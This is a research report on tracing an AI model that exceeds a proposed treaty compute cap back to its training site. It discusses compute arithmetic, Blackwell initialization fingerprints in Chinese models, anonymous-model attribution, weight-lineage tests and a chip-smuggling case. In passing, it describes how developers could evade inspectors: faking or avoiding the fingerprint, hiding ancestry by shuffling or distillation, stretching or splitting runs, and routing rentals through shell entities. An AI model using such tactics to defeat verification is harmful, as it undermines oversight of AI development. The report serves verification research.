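# Linking an AI model that broke a compute limit to the data center where it was trained

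## Why proof of a violation does not name a place

A compute cap limits the total number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one AI model. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, have drafted a treaty with such a cap. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets it at 10^24 FLOP, a little below what some leading models took to train in 2025. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that confidently before training, so they use compute as a proxy. An over-cap model is one trained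 with more compute than the cap allows.

Training runs on AI chips, processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell series. Engineers network thousands of them into a cluster to work on one job, and the cluster sits in a facility, a building or campus that inspectors could visit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the size of these clusters as a main reason to verify agreements through compute, since large clusters are easier to detect and count than data or algorithms. That is a fair argument about finding clusters, but a violation can also come to light when somebody publishes a model and outsiders download it, examine it and show that it is over the cap. The inspectors then have proof of a breach but don't know which facility to visit. Localization means narrowing the candidate sites, the facilities that the evidence so far has not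 ruled out, ideally to one.

No international agreement with a compute cap is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to open a channel for AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*), but neither step limits training. Two months later, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*) wrote that verification mechanisms varied in maturity and still needed more research and testing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*) think states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort.

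So most of the evidence on localization comes from disputes over export controls. The United States restricts which AI chips Chinese companies may buy, and when a Chinese lab releases a strong model, people want to know which chips trained it, who held them and where they were. An investigation under a compute cap would look for the same facts, although the legal test is different. In an export-control case, the type of chip can be enough to establish the offence, while under a compute cap it would only be a clue.

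### What a released model reveals

The weights of a model are the numbers that training adjusts, often hundreds of billions of them, and a developer who releases a model openly publishes the file that contains them. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models and data centers, explains the usual estimate of training compute in its documentation, Epoch AI's *Estimation*:

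training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A parameter is roughly one weight, and a token is a word or part of one. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Only "active" parameters count because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

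An investigator can work out the number of active parameters from the released files. The number of training tokens is harder to find because the weights contain no record of it. It comes from the developer's technical report, if there is one. Without a report, Epoch AI can make a much rougher estimate of training compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known. Epoch AI gives its estimates one of three confidence grades, with 90% intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction.

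For proving a violation, even the worst of these may be good enough. Take an invented model with 250 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. The formula gives about 5×10^25 FLOP, fifty times the cap in the MIRI draft, so the model would still be over the cap if the estimate were 31 times too high. (The date is a separate matter. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had already trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and their draft prohibits only new training above that level.)

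None of this evidence shows where the model was trained. The formula has no term for time or place, and when developers upload the weights, they don't include records that would show either, such as job logs, electricity bills and rental contracts. The closest thing to a physical trace is a hardware fingerprint, a numerical pattern in the weights that shows what kind of chip created them. Researchers have found such fingerprints in some Chinese models, but many data centers use the same kind of chip.

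### The links between a model and a building

An investigator has to connect the model to its developer, the developer to whoever held the chips, the holder to a campus, and the campus to a building or a single hall inside it. Each link needs its own evidence, and even very strong evidence for one link does not support the next.

A model's developer is often easy to identify, since labs put their names on their work. If the origin is disputed, investigators can compare the weights with those of known models, follow the staff, or talk to insiders. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten verification methods. Of these, whistleblowers and inspections of AI developers (interviews, audits of documents and training records) are the most directly relevant to identifying the developer.

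Knowing who developed a model does not establish who held the chips, because the developer may own neither the data center nor the machines in it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) distinguishes the data center, a physical space, from its operator, the actor responsible for it. A developer can rent from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing time on its own chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent capacity in other jurisdictions and so evade checks that rely on chip shipments or location. This looks like the easiest link for a violator to break, because the rental leaves little evidence outside the two companies' own files. The useful clues are contracts, payments and customer records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers keep usage logs tied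 to verified customer identities, which would show whose chips the developer used if the provider's government handed them over.

Investigators can use records and images to trace chips from their holder to a campus. Customs and sales records can link chips to a buyer, and sometimes to a delivery address. Satellite images can show cooling equipment and electrical substations, and infrared images can show waste heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' documents, since data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, and social media posts or news reports about construction. A chip registry, a record of who holds each AI chip and where it is installed, would make much of this work unnecessary. Images are limited evidence because many data centers do not train AI, as MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart paper notes when it recommends tracking chips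 in preference to data centers. An image of a large, hot, power-hungry building can help show that it is a data center, but reveals very little about what its chips were used for in the past.

The clues for narrowing the search from a campus to a single hall are the electricity use of individual buildings, the operator's job records and the people who worked there. Inspectors who find the right hall can count its servers, but they still have to link those servers to the model. Wasil and colleagues think that inspections would probably need chips with activity logs before they could detect a finished training run.

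### Turning the finding into a search profile

The compute estimate does help with the search, because it implies something about the size of the cluster:

chips needed = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training)

Suppose that other evidence points to Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. Lenovo Press lists its peak at 2.25×10^15 FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Chips in a real training run fall well short of the peak because they wait for memory and for one another, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilization of large runs. At 35%, over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), a run of 5×10^25 FLOP needs

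5×10^25 ÷ (2.25×10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8×10^6) ≈ 8,200 chips.

The cluster's power draw can be estimated from its number of chips. Each B200 draws up to 1,000 watts, according to NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary*. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, which gives just under 2 kW per chip and about 16 MW for the cluster. NVIDIA's *DGX B200* specifications give a similar figure, with a complete eight-chip server drawing at most about 14.3 kW, or 1.8 kW per chip before cooling.

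The weakest assumption here is the 90-day training time, which is a guess. For a given chip and utilization, the compute estimate determines only the total chip-days, about 735,000, and the total electricity, about 35 gigawatt-hours. The developer could have reached those totals quickly with many chips or slowly with few.

| Length of the run | B200 chips | Power at full load |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 16,300 | 32 MW |
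| 90 days | 8,200 | 16 MW |
| 180 days | 4,100 | 8 MW |
| 270 days | 2,700 | 5 MW |

Nine months is a reasonable upper limit for the length of a training run, since Epoch AI finds economic reasons to think that longer runs are sub-optimal. But those reasons apply to developers who want a competitive model at a sensible price, and a developer hiding from inspectors might accept the inefficiency of a longer run.

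The profile also depends on the other inputs. A 90-day run needs between 5,700 and 9,500 chips, depending on where utilization falls in Epoch AI's range. Training in FP8, an 8-bit format for which NVIDIA lists twice the BF16 speed, would halve the number if utilization stayed the same. The compute estimate may also be off by a factor of 3, even in the best of Epoch AI's grades. If these errors and the error in duration all fall in the same direction, the cluster could draw less than 1 MW or more than 100 MW. The fiftyfold margin made the violation easy to prove because proof required only a lower bound, but it doesn't help locate the cluster, which requires knowing its actual size.

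Even the central figure of 16 MW fits many sites. Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle campus in Indiana at about 1.1 gigawatts, so the run would have used roughly 1.5% of its power. Any campus of that size remains a candidate, since the rest of it could have been doing ordinary work. Small dedicated sites also remain candidates, and they are hard to detect from above. Scher and colleagues rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for finding clusters equivalent to 10,000 or more of Nvidia's older H100 chips, but only somewhat useful at 1,000. A B200 has a little over twice the peak speed of an H100, so the 90-day cluster is equivalent to about 18,500 H100s and the 180-day cluster to about 9,300. Extending the run from 90 to 180 days would therefore bring a stand-alone cluster below the 10,000 mark. Spreading the run over several sites would make each cluster smaller still, and MIRI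 notes that monitoring large data centers gives cheaters a reason to do this.

The profile can rule out sites that lacked enough power for the training run over any plausible duration, and sites that opened after the model's release. If there is a hardware fingerprint, it can also rule out sites with the wrong kind of chips. This helps shorten the list of candidate sites, but it doesn't identify which one trained the model.

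### Two ways to get the place wrong

Investigators may name the wrong site, or they may name a region too large to inspect.

Naming the wrong site wastes an inspection, and inspections are scarce. A challenge inspection is an inspection of a named place, requested by a party that suspects a violation there. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 a year in any one country, and the governing council must approve each by consensus. Inspecting the wrong site uses up one of these and tries the council's patience. It also exposes the secrets of an operator who did nothing wrong and shows the real violator where the investigators are looking. Perhaps worst, the clean result is easy to mistake for proof that no violation occurred, even though anyone can still download the over-cap model.

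A finding such as "somewhere in Southeast Asia" can be true and well supported but too vague for an inspector to act on. If the description leaves sixty candidate sites in one country, then at 20 inspections a year the last visit comes at the end of the third year, long after an operator could have wiped the logs and moved the chips. Nuclear inspectors in North Korea in the early 1990s had outside intelligence that helped them get from suspicion to particular places. Without similar help, inspectors looking for a data center would have only a region to go on.

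With a fixed body of evidence, a shorter list of candidate sites is more likely to omit the true one. One missing contract could overturn an accusation against a single building, while naming a region is safer but less useful. Any claim about where a model was trained therefore needs to estimate, at least roughly, how many candidate sites remain and how likely it is that the true site is among them. A list of 60 sites that almost certainly includes the true one may be a good result for investigators who can check every site against a chip registry. A list of five with an even chance of including it could be more useful to investigators with satellite pictures and 20 visits a year.

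## What the weights of six Chinese models revealed about their chips

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small research group called Unemployment Labs, showed that a model's published weights can reveal what type of chip its developer first created them on. The group's study, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, finds that the weights of six open models from four Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group) match Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Exporting those chips to China requires a US licence, and there are no reports of anyone receiving one.

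American officials and journalists had already said that DeepSeek and Moonshot were using Blackwells, but they had published no technical evidence. Developers often don't disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* analyzed the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's model-sharing site and found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of them. DePue's method needs only the weights, so an investigator can use it on an open model without the developer's help.

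### How a chip leaves a trace

Before training begins, engineers give the weights starting values, a step called initialization. The values come from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from one initial number, the seed. PyTorch, the software that most labs use for training, has a generator called Philox. Anyone who runs it with the same seed and settings gets the same numbers, which helps researchers repeat experiments.

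Large models have billions of weights, so the chip divides the work of filling them among many threads, which are small streams of work that run at the same time. Each thread has its own sequence of numbers, which depends on the seed and the thread's position in the order. The first thread fills the first weight, the second fills the second, and so on. Once every thread has filled one weight, the first thread puts its second number in the next empty weight.

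Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains this by imagining a team of writers who fill a row of numbered boxes. Four writers, A to D, are enough to show the effect. Each has their own fixed list of numbers (writer A's is A1, A2, A3 and so on).

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
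| Three writers | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | A4 | B4 | C4 |
| Four writers | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |

The two rows hold the same number only in the first three boxes, however many boxes there are. Someone who knew the lists and found A2 in box 5 could work out that there had been four writers.

On an Nvidia chip, the number of "writers" depends on the number of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the chip's processing units. PyTorch uses 2,048 threads per SM if the block of weights is large enough to occupy the whole chip.

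| Chips | SMs | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell: B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The seed determines the lists of numbers, and the SM count determines where each number goes. An investigator with the right seed but the wrong SM count would put most of the numbers in the wrong places. In a block of 100 million weights, the H100 and B200 arrangements would agree on only the first 270,336 positions, less than 0.3% of the total. Chips with the same SM count leave identical traces, so the method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H200, or a B200 from a B300.

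Training then overwrites most of this, but not all. A model's vocabulary usually includes reserved tokens that never occur in the training data, and the weights for those tokens keep their starting values almost exactly. Every other trained weight is its starting value plus whatever training added, so a faint resemblance can survive.

Even a faint resemblance between trained weights and their starting values can be detected if there are many weights to compare. The correlation between two unrelated lists of *n* random numbers typically differs from zero by about 1/√*n*, so a measured correlation of *r* is about *r*√*n* standard deviations, or sigma, above the zero expected by chance. If 25 million trained weights have a correlation of only 0.01 with the right starting values, that is 0.01 × √25,000,000 = 50 sigma.

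The investigator knows neither the seed nor the SM count and has to search for both. Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout to find the one that best reproduced the surviving pattern. With so many attempts, some wrong combination is bound to fit fairly well, and the researchers estimate that the best chance match would reach about 8 sigma. They also kept some weights out of the search and tested the winning combination on them without adjusting it. A combination that fit the first set by luck would not be expected to fit the second.

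### Six matches with Blackwell

| Company | Earlier model that matches Hopper | Models that match B200 or B300 | Models that match GB200 or GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | V4-Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | none | Kimi K3 (July 2026), K3.1-Pro (November 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) | none |
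| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | none | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest test that Unemployment Labs reports reaches 20 sigma. The expected result from chance is 8 sigma, so coincidence is not a serious explanation. However, the six models are probably not six separate cases, because K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with more post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behavior.

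DePue also repeated the initialization on real chips, with results reported in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026). Standard PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's starting weights with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of those rows were identical to the last bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. For K3, a GB200 with the recovered seed reproduced all 13 rows that had survived training. A row in a large model typically holds thousands of numbers, so even 13 rows provide many values to compare.

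Developers had disclosed the hardware behind 24 of the models that Unemployment Labs examined, and the method agreed with the disclosure every time. This is good evidence for the method, but it could still make occasional mistakes. A method that was wrong 12% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right. For example, the technical report for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra lists the GB200 for one phase of training, and the model's weights match 152 SMs.

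The method does not link every model to Blackwell. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialized AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in the model's weights.

In at least one case, the fingerprint casts doubt on an informed guess. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a July 2026 analysis on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, assumed that Moonshot had the equivalent of thousands of Hopper chips but no GB200 systems that it could deploy on a large scale. K3's weights match a GB200 or GB300. That shows only that Moonshot could use at least one such chip, but an investigator who had relied on the analysis would have been looking for the wrong machines.

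### Initialization is not training

In a post on X, reproduced in PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), DePue called the result "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four labs had built their newest models on Blackwells. The study itself calls the patterns only "strongly suggestive" of initialization on Blackwell, and says they support but do not prove the inference that the models were also trained on Blackwells. Some press coverage dropped this distinction, including Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

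This distinction matters for finding the data center. Initialization is a tiny part of the work, and a lab could do it on one machine, save the result, and load it onto a different type of cluster in another country. The fingerprint would then identify the chip in the first machine rather than those in the cluster where months of training broke the limit.

Normally the training program creates the starting weights when it launches, on the chips that will do the training, and a lab with no reason to separate the two steps probably won't. The 24 disclosed cases are evidence for this as well as for the accuracy of the method, because the hardware that developers said they had used to train or build their models matched the fingerprint of the hardware used for initialization each time. But these developers were open about their hardware, and a lab that expects inspectors has a reason to create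 the starting weights on different chips.

It also seems unlikely that the labs initialized their models on Blackwells and then moved to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to pretrain large ones (pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training). The labs could still have moved from Blackwells to Hoppers, however, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have both trained large models on Hoppers before.

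Two models show that the hardware can change during development. Nemotron-3 Ultra's technical report links the GB200 to only one phase. Most of the weights in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, released six weeks before K3, are from the Hopper era, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot presumably added something new to an older model.

K2.7-Code illustrates a problem that would be worse under a compute cap than in an export-control case. A model's fingerprint passes to anything built on its weights. Suppose a developer downloads a model that was under the cap and trains it further, until the total compute exceeds the cap. The published weights would still carry the fingerprint of the chip that created the original, perhaps years earlier and at another company. Inspectors who looked for a data center with that type of chip would be looking for the wrong one.

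### Other chips and false fingerprints

The SM count identifies a Blackwell only if nothing else produces the same arrangement of weights. Unemployment Labs found one other chip that can, AMD's MI300X. The researchers confirmed that it fills the weights in the same order as a Blackwell when an engineer configures it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units.

To tell Nvidia chips from AMD chips, Unemployment Labs used tiny differences in how they perform one particular calculation. In V4-Flash, it found 377 values for which the two makers' chips would give different results. The published weights matched the Nvidia result for 363 of these, the AMD result for none, and neither for the remaining 14, which is conclusive evidence that the model used Nvidia chips. The test was inconclusive for the other five models. Unemployment Labs still considers AMD very unlikely for them, since a lab would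 have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious benefit. It would be hard to disagree with that reasoning for a lab that did not know about the method.

It would send inspectors looking for the data center to sites with the wrong brand of chip. It matters less in an export-control case, because the MI300X is also restricted.

Labs now know about the method, and avoiding it looks easy. The generator is a published algorithm, so a developer could compute the starting values on an ordinary processor, which has no SMs, or write a program that places the numbers as an H100 would. Hiding the trace afterwards is harder, because a developer could easily replace the rows for unused tokens, but the faint correlation would remain in the trained weights.

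Before the study, in February 2026, The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* relayed a Reuters report in which a senior US official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing its next model. Two months later, DeepSeek published V4 with the fingerprints in it. Perhaps the company removed other traces and did not know about this one. A Blackwell fingerprint in a model from before November 2026 deserves more trust than a Hopper fingerprint in a later one, because a developer who wants to mislead inspectors can now choose which fingerprint to leave.

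DePue put the code and samples of the weights on GitHub, so other researchers can repeat part of the work. As of mid-November, Antipov knew of no independent confirmation of all the findings. Neither the four labs nor Nvidia appeared to have responded publicly to the study by then.

### How large the clusters were

The fingerprint doesn't show how many chips were used. Unemployment Labs estimated that number with the compute arithmetic from the previous section, assuming 35% utilization and runs of two to three months (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash). The last column below converts the full range of chip counts to power at just under 2 kW per chip, the figure for a B200. The GB200 and GB300 draw somewhat more.

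| Model | Best estimate of Blackwell chips | Range | Approximate power over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 0.5–9 MW |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 1.5–12 MW |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 2–16 MW |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 0.4–4 MW |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 0.8–13 MW |

As a check, Unemployment Labs applied the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, compared with the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed. This supports the formula, but DeepSeek had published the main inputs for V3. Moonshot gave no chip type, chip count, token total or chip-hours for K3, according to 华尔街见闻, so most of the inputs for K3 are estimates.

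Unemployment Labs also probably revised its estimates upwards within days. The best estimates in the table add up to 6,600 to 9,250 chips, but on 16 November Antipov gave a total of about 12,000 for the five runs, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. He gave about 4,500 for K3 and about 3,000 for V4-Pro. These two figures fall inside the original ranges, which suggests that investigators should use the ranges rather than the best estimates. As Owen notes, Unemployment Labs itself expresses little confidence in the numbers.

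K3 is the kind of model that a compute cap is meant to prevent. With about 104 billion active parameters, it would have passed the 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft after 1.6 trillion training tokens, and developers of large models commonly use many times that. Yet its cluster may have been small. GB200s mostly come in liquid-cooled racks of 72, so 2,000 to 3,000 of them would fill about 28 to 42 racks, which would fit in one hall of a modest data center. At the low end of its range, MiniMax-M3 would have needed 25 eight-chip servers.

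Unemployment Labs puts the cost of the largest of these clusters at $150 million to $200 million, at roughly $70,000 per chip. A purchase that large would appear in the buyer's accounts, but the labs may have rented the chips instead. At an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, renting 3,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $26 million.

### Which sites remain

The study states that its findings do not establish where the chips were, how the labs got access to them, or whether anyone broke export law. A B300 fills the weights in the same order in Shenzhen as in Malaysia. Chinese companies also commonly rent Nvidia chips abroad. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the fund manager Stephen Wu says in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The competing claims about where Moonshot trained K3 and where DeepSeek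 trained V4 therefore rest on other evidence.

The fingerprint can rule out sites. If the chips that initialized K3 also trained it, the training can't have happened at a site with only Hoppers, only Chinese chips or only B200s. A site with a few dozen GB200s is also ruled out, since even the low estimate is 1,000. Timing rules out a few more. K3 came out in July 2026, so a training run of two to three months must have started by about May, too early for a site that installed its first GB200s in June.

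The fingerprints suggest that DeepSeek may have trained its models on more than one cluster. V4-Flash and V4-Pro came out in the same month, but V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, while V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300. The clusters could be on one campus or in different countries. An inspection that found B300s and confirmed that V4-Flash was trained on them would not show where V4-Pro was trained.

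Investigators can eliminate sites this way only if they know which chips each site holds, and satellite images cannot show whether a hall contains B200s or H100s. They would need sales records, customs data or a chip registry. Without such records, they would have to keep nearly every site on the list, even if they knew exactly which chip to look for.

Even with an inventory, it would be a mistake to rule out the other sites completely. Suppose that 15 sites on a hypothetical list of 60 candidates have enough GB200s or GB300s, and that investigators see a 90% chance that the same type of chip did both the initialization and the training. If they have no other reason to prefer one site to another, each of the 15 has a 6% chance of being the training site, and each of the other 45 has about a 0.2% chance. That is a good reason to visit the 15 first, and they could be in any country that has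 the chips.

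## Who made the model, and where its engineers went

An investigator with fifteen sites that have the right chips needs to know who trained the model before most other records are useful, because data centers keep rental contracts under the customer's name and airlines keep bookings under the passenger's. Most labs put their names on their models, but in 2026 Xiaomi and Zhipu both tested large models in public without saying who had made them, and many people guessed the wrong company for Xiaomi's.

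### Models without a name

On March 11, 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform where programmers can query dozens of models. It carried no developer's name, and many people took it for V4, DeepSeek's unreleased model. Reuters described the evidence in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*. In Reuters' tests, the chatbot gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. Its profile page listed a trillion parameters and room for a million tokens of text at once, which matched what Chinese media expected of V4. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought the model's reasoning style was the strongest sign because it is hard to disguise.

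Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, disagreed. He saw differences between Hunter Alpha and DeepSeek's existing models in their architecture and how they handled tokens, and concluded that Hunter Alpha was probably not V4.

Ozkul was right. On March 18, Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, and OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* page now identifies it that way too. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reports that Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's model team, is a former DeepSeek researcher who worked on its R1 model. This may explain some of the confusion, because researchers take their methods with them when they change employers. A familiar style of reasoning may therefore help identify the people who developed it but not the company they work for now.

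For a week, many people wrongly guessed that DeepSeek had made MiMo-V2-Pro. The mistake did no harm, but under a compute cap it could have misled inspectors. The model has 42 billion active parameters, so it would have passed the 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft after about 4 trillion training tokens, which is not many for a model of this kind. Inspectors who trusted the guess would have searched DeepSeek's contracts and its engineers' travel and found nothing about this model.

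Testers did better with Ox Alpha, another anonymous model, which reached OpenRouter on August 20. They looked at its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Developers often build their own, so the same passage can produce very different token counts, which users can see. One tester compared ten models on 11 short probes, according to 凤凰网's *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026). Ox Alpha matched Zhipu's GLM models on all 11, while no other company's model matched on more than four. On a probe made of digits, Ox Alpha and GLM both used 29 tokens and DeepSeek used 98. Another tester, Ben Davis, got the same counts as GLM-5.3 on 25 prompts, apart from a constant difference of 75 tokens. He also found that Ox Alpha converted video into tokens just as an earlier GLM model did. Davis was "99% sure" that Zhipu had made Ox Alpha, according to 李's *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*.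 Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI, confirmed on August 26 that it had made the model.

Token counts are better evidence than style because anybody can repeat the measurement. But they identify only the tokenizer, and a developer who wanted to mislead investigators could use one published by another company.

Correctly identifying Ox Alpha's developer did not show where the model was trained. While the model was still anonymous, Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, pointed out that nobody knew whose servers it ran on. Z.AI later said that Chinese-made chips had handled every request during the test, but did not name the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). Z.AI could still have trained the model on different chips somewhere else, and the newest Zhipu model that Unemployment Labs could read has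 a Hopper fingerprint.

The quickest way to identify the developer of a model like these is probably to ask the platform, which must know where it sends users' queries. OpenRouter did not respond to Reuters about Hunter Alpha, but inspectors with legal powers could require an answer. If the developer has instead published the weights anonymously, there may be no intermediary to ask, but investigators can compare the weights with those of other models.

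### What a model's ancestry shows

Many developers start from an existing model's weights instead of random numbers, and often don't mention it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent model. A lineage test compares two sets of weights to see whether they share an origin.

The simplest version compares the numbers at the same positions in both files and scores their similarity on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. Further training usually changes each weight only a little, so a descendant stays close to its ancestor. Two models that started from different random numbers are no more similar than chance would produce. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares about half a million values for each type of weight, among other signals. A compressed copy of the French model Mistral-7B scored 0.998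 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test with eight possible parents, the tool identified the right one for all 13 models, and it raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons of unrelated models.

A developer can defeat the simple version by shuffling the units inside each layer, which changes the position of the weights but not what the model does. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, found a way around this. Let W_in be the weights that lead into a layer's units, W_out the weights that lead out of them, and P the shuffle. The shuffled weights look nothing like the originals, but their product is the same:

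(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

Thakur and Khoury compare these products. They first subtract a pattern that training creates in all models of this type, related or not, and then average the similarity over the layers. They tried the method on Meta's Llama 2 and ten models with a similar or identical design.

| Model compared with Llama 2 | Who did the later training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Meta | 0.995 |
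| Vicuna | a team outside Meta | 0.996 |
| Code Llama | Meta | 0.336 |
| Seven models trained from scratch | other developers | below 0.001 |

Vicuna scores as high as Meta's own Chat model. Code Llama, also from Meta, scores far lower because Meta trained it much more heavily after Llama 2. So the score reflects how far later training moved the weights, not who did that training or where. It is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two related models came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) treats the direction of descent as a separate problem to solve once the family is known, though release dates will often settle it.

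*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) counts 27 NVIDIA Nemotron models that started from the weights of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. An investigator who traced one of these models back to Qwen would end up at Alibaba, even though NVIDIA did the later training.

Ancestry would be better evidence of who developed the model if the ancestor had never been published, since only its owner, or someone who had stolen or been given the weights, could have built on it. But the test needs both sets of weights, and investigators would have to get the unpublished set from the lab they suspect. A developer can also avoid leaving any detectable ancestry by using distillation, which means training a fresh model to imitate another model's outputs. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distilled models scored about 0.002 against the models they imitated, no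 higher than unrelated models.

Lineage findings can also be hard to settle in public. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the layers of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued about the number for days until somebody showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on this measure. The two describe their own tool's results as statistical consistency, "not proof". Even if the anonymous group was right about where Huawei got its starting weights, that wouldn't help find the data center where Huawei continued the training.

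### Sixty hard drives to Malaysia

If the developer is known, investigators can look at where its staff traveled. Huang and Lin (2025) described the best-documented case in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*. In early March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, where the engineers loaded the data. By June they were back in China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

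A cluster of that size could break a strict compute cap. Huang and Lin don't give the type of chip, but if each server held eight H100s, a common arrangement, the cluster had 2,400 of them. At 35% utilization they would have reached 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks.

The trip left several traces, including the flights and the drives, which the engineers split among four suitcases to avoid making Malaysian customs suspicious. The year before, they had packed all the drives in one suitcase. The company had first used the same data center in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. As Nvidia and its vendors began to check more strictly who was using the chips, the data center asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead. The company then registered one in Kuala Lumpur, and the registry document lists three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as the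 parent. The data center would also have had a rental contract, though outsiders could not simply look it up.

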